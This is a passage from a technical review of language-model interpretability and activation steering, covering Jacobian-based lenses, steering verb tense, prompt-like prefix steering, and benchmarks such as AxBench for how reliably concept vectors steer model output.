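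Earlier experiments with single-token concepts addressed this risk by comparing the effects of swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer. In the layers where the model seems to hold intermediate concepts, swapping the concept changed the output more, which suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer. But when an outside team repeated the experiments on Qwen3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective for some of the prompts they examined. A similar comparison for phrases would help show what the derived vectors contain.

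The swaps also measure only the rank of one answer immediately after the edit, which is much less than control over a text. An answer ranked tenth is usually not what the model would write. The swaps don't show whether the model would keep writing about Saudi Arabia for a whole paragraph, or whether the paragraph would be fluent. They also don't measure damage to unrelated facts, which Sakata and colleagues did measure for the classes of names.

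### How far to trust the underlying lens

Concept Lens takes its clues, its transfer between layers and its scoring from the J-lens, so it inherits that method's errors. An independent test on GPT-2 found large errors when it compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model would write next. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse in all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it did worse in 22 of 23 layers and better by one rank in the other. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens's median rank for this token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

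The J-lens is meant to show what a model may say later, not mainly to predict the next token. But it also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, and computing it from 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. The test didn't look for unspoken concepts, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The test results are a reason not to assume that the J-lens works on small, old models, but they don't contradict the findings on larger ones.

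The same test showed that a lens can score well on next-token ranks by favouring tokens that are frequent everywhere. The J-lens beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers once the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix. Across 60 prompts, however, this version produced only nine different top tokens, all common fillers.

A reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment on the J-lens was more favourable. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the main results on Qwen3.6 27B, using only 25 short texts to compute the matrices. The reviewer found the swaps of intermediate concepts especially convincing, but regards the J-lens as a rough approximation that will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. The reviewer therefore considers it more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. Errors in a vector should matter more for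 editing than for reading, because an edit adds the whole vector, including its inaccurate part, to the hidden state.

The work on Qwen also gave an example of how a model's vocabulary limits what the J-lens can show. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese expressions that take several words in English, including "什么意思" ("what meaning"). The J-lens often showed such tokens after ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks in poems. Subtracting their vectors made the model worse at working out the context, though the team considers this result preliminary. An English-language model may represent the same concept but have no token that the J-lens could use to show it.

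R-lens tries to correct errors that build up as the Jacobians pass backwards through many layers. It changes the rules for tracing effects backwards but leaves the model's normal computation unchanged. For example, when the model multiplies 2 by 3, the result is 6, but multiplying each number by the product's derivative with respect to that number gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. R-lens halves each contribution so that the total is 6. It also treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, and simplifies the derivatives of the model's non-linear functions in a similar way.

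These changes make some concepts readable at much earlier layers. In a prompt about the athlete Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. For "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th place. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested. In most of the other models, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, so the clearer readings also seem to reflect what the model uses.

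R-lens helps Concept Lens mainly by giving it better clues. It raised the success rate on the 2,400 prompts by 15 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. When Gong and colleagues supplied the right phrase, R-lens did better in two models and worse in three, and it improved the swaps only slightly.

Yan and colleagues explain mathematically why the J-lens should work less well in early layers. They compare its average slope with the slope of the best straight-line fit, which predicts the average of the current and future last-layer states from the current hidden state. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the two are equal:

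E[J] = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Here y is the average last-layer state that the fit predicts. Approximating a function with its average slope can introduce two kinds of error. The average slope can differ from the slope of the best linear fit, and even the best fit can't follow a curve. For example, f(h) = h³ has slope 3h² at each point. If h has a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the slope of the best fit are both 3. If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1, but the best fit has a slope of 0.6. Yan and colleagues found that both kinds of error shrink towards the last layer in Qwen3 8B.

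Treating any departure from the best fit as an error is questionable, because a linear fit also picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept. If hidden states about France usually lead to text about Paris, the fit will predict Paris from them, even when the model is representing only France. The invited reviewer argues that Jacobians avoid much of this problem because they measure the effect of a tiny change in the concept. Some of the J-lens's departure from the best fit may therefore be what makes it useful for reading intermediate steps.

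Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs produces most of the effect in the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a nearby one, and others involve a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. Averaging only the strongest 20% of pairs raised their measure of how widely the expected concepts appear in the readout from 18.7 to 22.1 across six tasks. But the measure fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4, for questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. These questions are the most similar to those Gong and colleagues used, so the filter may not help much with reading phrases.

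---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S2 because the researcher reports that the tool refused that paper, under any address, as "not to be used". The researcher asks you to confirm its use, and I saw no confirmation. I described the J-lens, Template Lens and Oracle Lens from the other pages, so the original paper's results for the two extensions are missing. They can be added if you approve the source.

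## Steering verb tense and aspect through a whole passage

Swapping one country for another inside a model changes a single answer. Steering a longer text is harder because the effect has to last for many tokens without otherwise damaging the text. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* using verb forms, which often take several words and are easy to check.

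Tense places an event in the past, present or future. Aspect describes how the event unfolds. For example, "was eating" presents it as ongoing, and "had eaten" presents it as complete. English has four aspects, and each can combine with any tense.

| | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | ate | eats | will eat |
| Progressive | was eating | is eating | will be eating |
| Perfect | had eaten | has eaten | will have eaten |
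| Perfect progressive | had been eating | has been eating | will have been eating |

In "will have been eating", "will" marks the future, while "have been" and "-ing" mark the aspect. To produce this form, a model has to make several consistent choices in a row.

### A direction for each tense and aspect

Klerings and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took 692 single-verb sentences from an annotated collection. Some verb forms are rare, so they had GPT-4o write more examples, which brought the total to 1,543.

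Linear discriminant analysis looks for directions that separate labelled groups. In the version that Klerings and colleagues took from Park and colleagues, the direction for a value w, such as "past", depends only on the sentences with that value:

ℓ_w ∝ Cov(h_w)⁻¹ E(h_w)

Here E(h_w) is the average hidden state for those sentences, and Cov(h_w) is the covariance matrix of those hidden states. In practice, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. As with the Fisher discriminant, coordinates that vary a lot within the group get less weight. The method computes each direction separately, so the tense and aspect directions don't have to be orthogonal.

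The directions for tense and aspect are nearly orthogonal. In Llama, the difference between future and past had a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the difference between progressive and perfect. Across all such pairs, at the layers where steering worked best, the average was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models largely encode tense and aspect independently. But random vectors with this many dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and Qwen's overlap, though small, is well above chance. A better test of independence is whether steering one property leaves the other unchanged.

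### Three writing tasks

The random sentence task uses 83 prompts, such as "Generate one sentence:", that leave the content open. In the repetition task, the model sees two sentences, each written twice, and has to repeat a third. In the translation task, the examples change the tense or aspect of a sentence, and the model has to make the same change to a new one. In the last two tasks, steering works against the examples. For instance, the model has to repeat "I jumped into the lake" while the steering vector pushes it towards the future tense.

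At every step, Klerings and colleagues added the target direction to the last token's hidden state at one layer. They then ran the finished text through the unsteered model and used probes to determine its tense and aspect. They counted an output as broken if it had no verb or repeated itself too much, and defined efficacy as the share of outputs that had the target tense or aspect and were not broken.

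For random sentences, efficacy was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen for tense, but only 66% and 51% for aspect. In the other two tasks, it ranged from 18%, for aspect in both models, to 73%, for tense in Qwen. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer and strength scored highest on the test prompts.

Aspect may be harder to steer than tense because it depends on more of the verb phrase. The word "will" is enough to mark the future tense, but "has" can begin either "has eaten" or "has been eating".

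Klerings and colleagues also measured selectivity, the share of outputs that met the same conditions and kept the other property unchanged. It averaged below 50%, partly because failed attempts lower it too. A setting with 18% efficacy, for example, can't have a selectivity above 18%. But they report that steering one property often changed the other, so near-orthogonal directions did not guarantee independent control.

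The efficacy score does not measure changes of topic, which were common. In all three published examples of steering a random sentence towards the present, Llama's output was about being a 25-year-old man or woman. To measure such changes, the researchers used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and is 1 when they are identical. The average similarity between steered and unsteered outputs was 0.56 for random sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for translation. A change of topic matters little when the task is to produce a random sentence, but it is an error in the repetition task. For example, "He has thought about this" became "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense but is not a repetition.

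### Strength, layer and position

The best strengths were between 5 and 25 in Llama and mostly between 100 and 250 in Qwen. Qwen's hidden states have larger norms, so the same addition changes them proportionally less. In both models, the norms also grow in later layers, and the best strength tended to rise with them. Sakata and colleagues corrected for these differences by multiplying their steering vectors by the norm of the hidden state.

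In Llama, which has 32 layers, steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 for tense and 14 to 19 for aspect. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, it worked best at layers 20 to 24. Probes could already detect both properties in the input embeddings, probably because words such as "will" indicate them. The layers where probes can detect a property are therefore a poor guide to where to steer it.

Subtracting the original tense or aspect as well as adding the new one lowered efficacy by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. One likely reason is that a fixed subtraction can overshoot. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 1) and the original value's direction is (1, 0), subtracting with a strength of 10 gives (−7, 1). Removing only the hidden state's component along that direction gives (0, 1), and this method mostly avoided the drop in efficacy.

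Klerings and colleagues tested the effect of position by steering different tokens in three examples per task. The table shows the results of steering Llama towards the past. Without steering, Llama answered "It is snowing." in both tasks.

| Steered position | Repeat "It is snowing." | Translate "It was snowing." into the present |
|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
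| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last token at every step | It was a day … | It was a year … |

Steering at the generated token "It" worked in both tasks because the model predicts the verb from the hidden state at that token. By the time the model processes "is", it has already generated a present-tense verb. Steering at every step changed the tense but also replaced the reference to snow.

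Steering only the last verb token in the prompt was not enough, even though that token may hold the meaning of the whole verb phrase. The model can still attend to the earlier tokens, which also carry the original tense. These are only a few examples, but they show that the main experiments steered more positions than some outputs needed.

All three tasks require a single sentence, so they don't show whether steering would keep the tense consistent across a paragraph with many verbs.

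### Adding a prompt position by position

Activation Addition, an early steering method, adds vectors only at the start of the prompt. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, describe it as follows:

1. Write two contrasting texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run both through the model up to a chosen layer.
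3. Subtract the hidden states position by position and multiply the differences by a strength.
4. Run the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the differences to its first positions in order, and let the model continue.

If the text has several tokens, the result is an ordered list of vectors, like a frame but made from hidden states. Unlike an average, it keeps the order of the tokens. It also shares a weakness with frames, because it matches tokens by position. One of the contrasts was "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". If each word is one token, the subtraction pairs them like this:

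| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | I | talk | about | weddings | constantly | space | space |
| Subtracted | I | do | not | talk | about | weddings | constantly |

Only the first position cancels exactly, and the others mix the intended contrast with differences between unrelated words. Steering at layer 20 with a strength of 4 still led GPT-2 XL to continue "I went up to my friend and said" with a remark about a wedding, but a strength of 100 garbled the text. The wedding remark was the most convincing of three examples, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

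A larger test steered GPT-2 XL with the vector for the single word "weddings" minus the vector for a space. At the best layer, over 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering at the start of the prompt can therefore affect the topic of the text that follows.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether the method works just like adding words to the prompt. Placing "weddings" before unrelated sentences raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on them by 13%, while the wedding vector left it almost unchanged. At layer 20, adding the difference between the input vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" had little effect, but adding the difference between their layer 20 hidden states made the text angrier. The effect therefore depends on what the model computes from the words. These tests don't isolate the role of order, which would require adding the same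 vectors in a different order.

Later methods usually dropped the token order. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues average the activation differences over many pairs of examples and add the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

### When one steered token can match a prompt

A prompt guides a whole answer without further intervention. In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu asked in *One Token Can Be Enough* when steering could have the same effect. Their theory covers one attention head at one layer, with the other hidden states fixed. The head outputs a weighted average of the visible tokens' value vectors. The weights depend on how well each token's key vector matches the query vector of the token being processed.

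Suppose the last token of the input has weight 1 and value 0, and the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 2. Appending a prompt token with weight 3 and value 4 gives the output

(4·2 + 1·0 + 3·4) / 8 = 2.5.

To produce the same output without the prompt token, steering has to give the last input token the combined weight of both tokens, 4, and their weighted average value, 3. The output is then (4·2 + 4·3)/8 = 2.5.

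The theorem guarantees that a suitable steering vector exists if some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value. One component of the vector moves the value to the required average, and another, along that direction, corrects the weight. The condition is mild because when a head maps a hidden state of 4,096 numbers to a value of 128 numbers, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and usually at least one of them affects the weight.

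The theorem also covers prompts of any length and steering at several positions with the same vector. However, it guarantees a match for only one query, and each new token the model generates has its own query. The match is guaranteed to hold if the change in the query is orthogonal to both the differences between the keys of the tokens involved and the change that steering makes to the keys. Otherwise, the relative attention weights can shift and the two outputs can diverge.

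With one prompt token and one steered token, there are at most two such directions. Each additional token can add another. If keys have 128 dimensions, the query can change freely in at least 126 dimensions for a one-token prompt and at least 117 for a ten-token prompt. Applying one vector to more tokens also lowers this minimum, which can make a prompt harder to imitate. Outside the free dimensions, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from them.

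Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B. As they added prompt tokens or steered positions, the number of free dimensions fell and the difference between the two outputs tended to grow. The difference also increased as they moved the query further from the free dimensions. These tests used the model's real attention computation, including the position encoding and normalisation that the theory leaves out.

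A real layer has many attention heads, and the same vector has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu give an example in which each of two heads has a vector that matches the prompt, but no single vector works for both. The theory also holds the states in later layers fixed, although a change in one layer alters them. The theorem therefore does not show that one steered token can replace a prompt in a full model.

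### How long to keep steering

Prefix Steering, the practical method, uses an ordinary difference of means rather than the vector from the theorem. It adds this difference from the final prompt token onwards for a fixed number of positions, sometimes only one. In OLMo 3 7B, the two kinds of vector had a positive cosine similarity but were only partly aligned, so the theorem is more a motivation for the method than an explanation of it.

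Zhu and Zhu tested Prefix Steering on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five goals were to refuse harmful requests, express positive sentiment, be polite, and write the last line of a maths solution in each of two formats. Another language model judged whether each output met the goal, and Zhu and Zhu used accuracy on multiple-choice or maths questions to measure the damage to general ability.

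Steering at one or five positions often kept much of the effect of continuous steering, with less loss of accuracy, though continuous steering gave stronger control in some cases. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering was better for refusals and plain-text answers.

The format results are the most informative because the model writes its final line only after a solution that can run to thousands of tokens. The effect of a change at the final prompt token can last that long because later tokens attend to the altered hidden state, because they continue the style of the earlier steered text, or both. The experiments don't separate these two mechanisms.

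Steering fewer positions may need more strength. If several positions receive equal attention, steering only one requires multiplying the strength by the number of positions to add the same total value. If attention is unequal, the factor is the positions' total attention weight divided by the weight of the chosen position. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by this rule produced the closest match in attention output of those tested. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) similarly set maximum strengths of 3 for steering all tokens and 50 or 80 for steering only the last prompt token.

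This may help explain why steering the final prompt token failed to change the tense in the examples from Klerings and colleagues, if they did not raise the strength to compensate. The tasks also differ. A refusal can begin with the next token and then continue on its own, whereas in the tense examples another word came before the verb and the supplied sentences favoured the original tense.

Another option is to spread a limited number of interventions over the text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) chooses the positions at random. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) steers mainly where the hidden state is furthest from the target. One version also tracks recent tokens, so it intervenes more often when the text keeps drifting from the target.

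With this version, steering about half the tokens achieved 89–92% of the full effect for fear and sadness. In a separate test of reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. Steering half the tokens gave 30.2 with randomly chosen positions and 23.9 with the tracking version. The emotion and fluency figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that one setting achieves both a strong emotional effect and fluent text.

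The choice of positions had the largest effect when there were few interventions. With the fewest, the two versions by Eshraghi and colleagues changed the text two to three times as much as random steering did. A similar rule might suit tense, which a model has to choose again at each new verb, but neither they nor Zhu and Zhu tested grammatical properties.

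## How reliably concept vectors steer, across hundreds of concepts

The best-known example of steering involves a multi-token name, the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, Anthropic found a direction for the bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amplifying that direction made Claude's answers focus on the bridge, as Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aggregate and conquer*. When the direction was amplified strongly, Claude described itself as the bridge.

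The direction came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

x ≈ b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, zᵢ is its strength, and most strengths are zero. Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for, so people or language models have to label the features afterwards. To amplify a feature f, researchers set its strength to a chosen value α and leave the rest of the hidden state as it was. The result is

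x + (α − z_f) d_f

If the bridge feature has a strength of 20 and the researchers set it to 300, they add 280 times its direction. This is ordinary activation steering, except that the amount added depends on how active the feature already was. The example shows that one vector can be enough to steer toward a concept whose name has several tokens, but it doesn't show how often such vectors work, because Anthropic picked this feature from among millions.

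### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts were labels that a language model had written for SAE features. Many describe the use of particular words or tokens, and others describe broader topics.

Each method had to bring a concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

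score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent answer that is all about the bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 1.33. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. The table shows averages over two layers in each of the two models.

| Method | Average score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
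| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

For prompting, another model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction per concept both to detect the concept and to produce text about it.

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, although both steer with a single direction. The low scores of simple vectors therefore reflect how researchers estimate the direction more than the limits of using only one. The difference of means was also among the best methods for detecting concepts, so it is another case of a direction that works better for detection than for steering.

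Even prompting received less than half the maximum score. Wu and colleagues did not score multi-token concepts separately, so we can't tell from their averages whether a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is harder to steer towards than a single-token word.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimates SAEs because of how it chose and labelled their features. A label may describe the texts that activate a feature without describing what the feature makes a model write. They labelled features of Gemma 2 using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with too few posts, as well as features with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50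 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each.

With GPT-4o as the judge, these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench's measure but below prompting. The comparison favours the SAE, because it excludes features that seemed unlikely to steer and takes LoRA's score from AxBench's own concepts rather than from the tags. Still, it shows that some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench average suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers trained these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. For someone who only wants text about baseball, that advantage is a good reason to use a prompt.

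### The 512-concept benchmark

Beaglehole and colleagues built a benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, places someone loves, personas, academic experts and moods. The concepts range from single words, such as "blood" and "overjoyed", to names and phrases, such as "Elon Musk", "behavioral economist" and "sarcastically playful".

In February 2026, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan used it in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* to test how concept vectors depend on the token they come from. The basic procedure has five steps:

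1. Take 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each.
2. Add a prefix to half of these prompts, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage."
3. At each layer, record the hidden state at one token near the end of every prompt.
4. Train a classifier on these hidden states to tell the two halves apart, and derive a concept vector from it.
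5. Add each layer's vector to the hidden states at every position while the model writes.

For step 4, Beaglehole and colleagues used a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It trains a non-linear classifier f and measures which directions its output is most sensitive to, using the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) measures how fast the classifier's output changes with each entry of the hidden state xᵢ. If three examples have the gradients (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), M has 4 and 0.67 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first coordinate matters most. The machine then trains a new classifier that gives more weight to differences along the important directions, and repeats the process. The concept vector is the direction with the largest value in the final M, which is (1, 0) in this example. M doesn't determine the vector's sign, so a further step picks the sign that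 correlates with the presence of the concept.

### How much the choice of token matters

All prompts for Llama 3.1 8B end with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the reply's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The table shows how often steering succeeded when Davarmanesh and colleagues took the vectors from each of these tokens. The last two columns give the results of their own methods.

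| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Attention-guided | With soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Places | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
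| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

For moods, success rose from 72.5% with the opening marker to 99.0% with the closing marker, but for fears it fell from 74.5% to 10.3%. The four tokens are the same in every prompt, so their hidden states can differ only through the information attention brings in from earlier text. A token that has received little information about the prefix gives a poor vector, even if the model represents the concept well elsewhere.

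For each layer, the attention-guided method chooses whichever of the four candidate tokens attends most strongly to the prefix in any of the prompts. The choice of token mattered more than the method for computing the vector. With the closing marker, which Beaglehole and colleagues had used throughout, the average was 42.1% for a simple difference of means and 49.3% for the RFM. With attention-guided tokens, the averages were 74.4% and 78.2%.

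Soft labels account for the fact that a prefix affects some prompts more than others. A prefix about a fear of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but an ordinary classifier labels both prompts 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues label each prompt with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the prefix, so prompts that hardly use the prefix have less influence on the vector. A difference of means can't use soft labels, but linear regression can, and they also improved its result, from 50.8% to 83.5%.

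The gain was less consistent in larger models. With the original 400 statements, soft labels raised the average from 74.7% to 83.0% in Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% in Llama 3.1 70B. With three times as many statements, soft labels did slightly better than ordinary labels in Llama 3.1 70B (84.3% versus 83.4%).

### What counts as a success

These percentages come from a lenient test. The steered model answers five questions per concept at several steering strengths, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer fits. A question counts as a success if its answer passes at any strength. If an unsuitable answer had a 10% chance of passing by accident, and the attempts were independent, trying six strengths would produce a success 47% of the time, and trying ten would produce one 65% of the time. Running random vectors through the same selection would show how large this effect actually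 is.

The main experiments used six steering strengths for ordinary labels and ten for soft labels in Llama 3.1 8B. But extending the range for ordinary labels left their average at about 78%, so the extra strengths don't explain the advantage of soft labels.

The published examples also ask for answers of 20 words or fewer, which makes it easier to stay on topic and fluent. When Llama 3.1 8B was steered towards Elon Musk, it produced an answer about being drawn to "building things from scratch", such as an app or a startup. That fits Musk, but also many other people. AxBench's score is stricter because a single answer must express the concept, follow the instruction and be fluent. A 95% success rate on the other benchmark therefore doesn't contradict a score of 0.24 out of 2 on AxBench.

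The benchmark mixes single words with phrases and doesn't score them separately, so its concept classes give only a rough indication of how well multi-token concepts steer. Personas and experts include many names and phrases, while moods are mostly single words. With soft labels, all three classes had success rates between 93.6% and 96.9%, so longer concept names don't seem to be a major obstacle under this lenient test.

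One reason may be that the method puts the whole name in a prefix and takes the vector from a token after the name, which has already received its meaning through attention. As with Concept Lens, this avoids having to decide which token of "behavioral economist" holds the concept. But the vector may then represent the instruction to play such a person instead of the concept alone.

### Why a vector works for one prompt and not another

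Even a vector that works well on average can have little effect on some prompts, or the opposite of the intended effect. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for causes in the training data, across 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. The concepts are behaviours rather than words or names. The fixed answers can be scored without a judge, but they can't show how steering would affect a longer text.

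Braun found two measures that predicted which behaviours were easier to steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each training pair. Suppose one set has two pairs with differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another has two pairs with differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both sets average to (1, 0), but the agreement is 0.995 for the first and only 0.45 for the second, because the differences in the second set point well away from their average.

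The other is separability, which is the distance between the two class averages divided by the standard deviation within the classes. If the averages are 2 units apart, the separability is 4 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 1 when the standard deviation is 2. Researchers can compute both measures before steering, so the measures can help screen out poor vectors.

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that better prompts alone won't fix unreliable steering. Braun concludes that vectors fail when a single direction poorly approximates how a model represents the behaviour. The results fit that explanation, but the training examples' directions could also agree poorly because the examples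 mix several behaviours, each with its own direction.

Both measures describe a whole set of prompts, so they can't predict which individual prompts will fail. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* tries to explain the differences between prompts. It still treats concepts as directions but doesn't require independent concepts to be at right angles. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap.

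The hypothesis defines an axis for each prompt, which is the direction from the original hidden state to one that would produce a fluent answer with the concept. A steering vector estimated from many examples will rarely point exactly along that axis, so it splits into a part along the axis and a part at right angles to it. The table shows this split for the steering vector (3, 1) and two prompts.

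| Prompt | Axis | Length along the axis | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | (0, 1) |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 3 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The vector is equally well aligned with both axes, and its off-axis part has length 1 in both cases, but that part points to opposite sides of the axis for prompts A and B. According to the hypothesis, this deviation helps if it contains more of the target concept than of all other concepts combined, and otherwise it delays or suppresses the concept. The name comes from describing each deviation by its position along the axis, distance from it and angle around it, as on a cylinder.

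The paper also proves that the axis and the steering vector don't determine which side helps, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. For example, if three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a difference of (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 units of the first plus 0.8 units of the second. The proof doesn't rule out predicting failures from other information, such as the full hidden state or the text of the prompt.

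### Testing the cylindrical account

The tests used 100 concepts from AxBench in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted, and one human annotator agreed with 94% of its labels in a sample of 102. The theory allows concepts with any number of tokens, but the tests don't separate concepts with short names from those with long ones.

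In the first test, the researchers gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to a prompt's axis. With this part, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also broke down sooner. The text was most stable when the part was removed entirely. This supports the claim that the two parts have different effects, although adding almost any large vector might also make text break down sooner.

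In another test, prompts with similar axes did not respond to steering at similar strengths (the correlation in Gemma was −0.034). This fits the prediction that which side helps varies unpredictably between prompts, but it would also fit other explanations, such as noisy measurements of the strength at which a concept first appears.

The evidence for the cylinder is weaker. To map it, the researchers optimised a set of vectors for a prompt, took the direction in which these varied most as the axis, and used the next two directions of greatest variation as the plane around it. This procedure would produce an axis and a plane from almost any set of vectors. The useful evidence comes from the regions of the plane that helped or hindered a concept, which stayed in roughly the same places as the steering strength grew.

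The account is also hard to use in practice. Finding a prompt's axis requires the hidden state for a version of the prompt that asks for the concept, and anyone who can write that version could use it instead of steering. The paper presents the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that researchers can't verify directly. If the hypothesis holds, a better average vector may not remove the differences between prompts.

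### When the readout moves and the text does not

Steering can also change a model's internal measure of a concept while leaving the generated text almost unchanged. Gangloff reported such a case in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (November 2026). The study covers mathematical concepts such as "ring", "abelian group" and "vector space" in two DeepSeek models derived from Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

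For each concept, a language model wrote up to 90 short texts that use the concept. The concept vector is the hidden state at the last token of each text, averaged over these texts, minus the average over all concepts. Gangloff measured steering strength relative to the length of a typical hidden state, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half that long.

One experiment steered texts about a concept towards a more general one, such as from abelian groups towards groups. Steering shifted the measured concept in the intended direction only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 in the larger model, and between 0.36 and 0.55 in the smaller one. Above 0.55, the text became incoherent.

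Gangloff measured the effect by running each finished text back through the unsteered model and projecting its average hidden state onto the concept vector, which gives the readout. Qwen 2.5 72B also compared the steered text with an unsteered one and judged which was more about the concept. As a reference, Gangloff inserted a sentence into unsteered texts that described the general concept but did not name it.

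| Change | Shift in the readout (standard deviations) | Shift in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted sentence | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| Steering at a strength of 0.55 | +0.21 | 0.00 to +0.01 |

Steering moved the readout further than the inserted sentence did, but the judge detected almost no change. The judge could detect the small amount of relevant content in the inserted sentence, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain this result. The readout is a poor measure of success because it uses the same vector as the steering. The projections in concept-guided decoding have the same problem.

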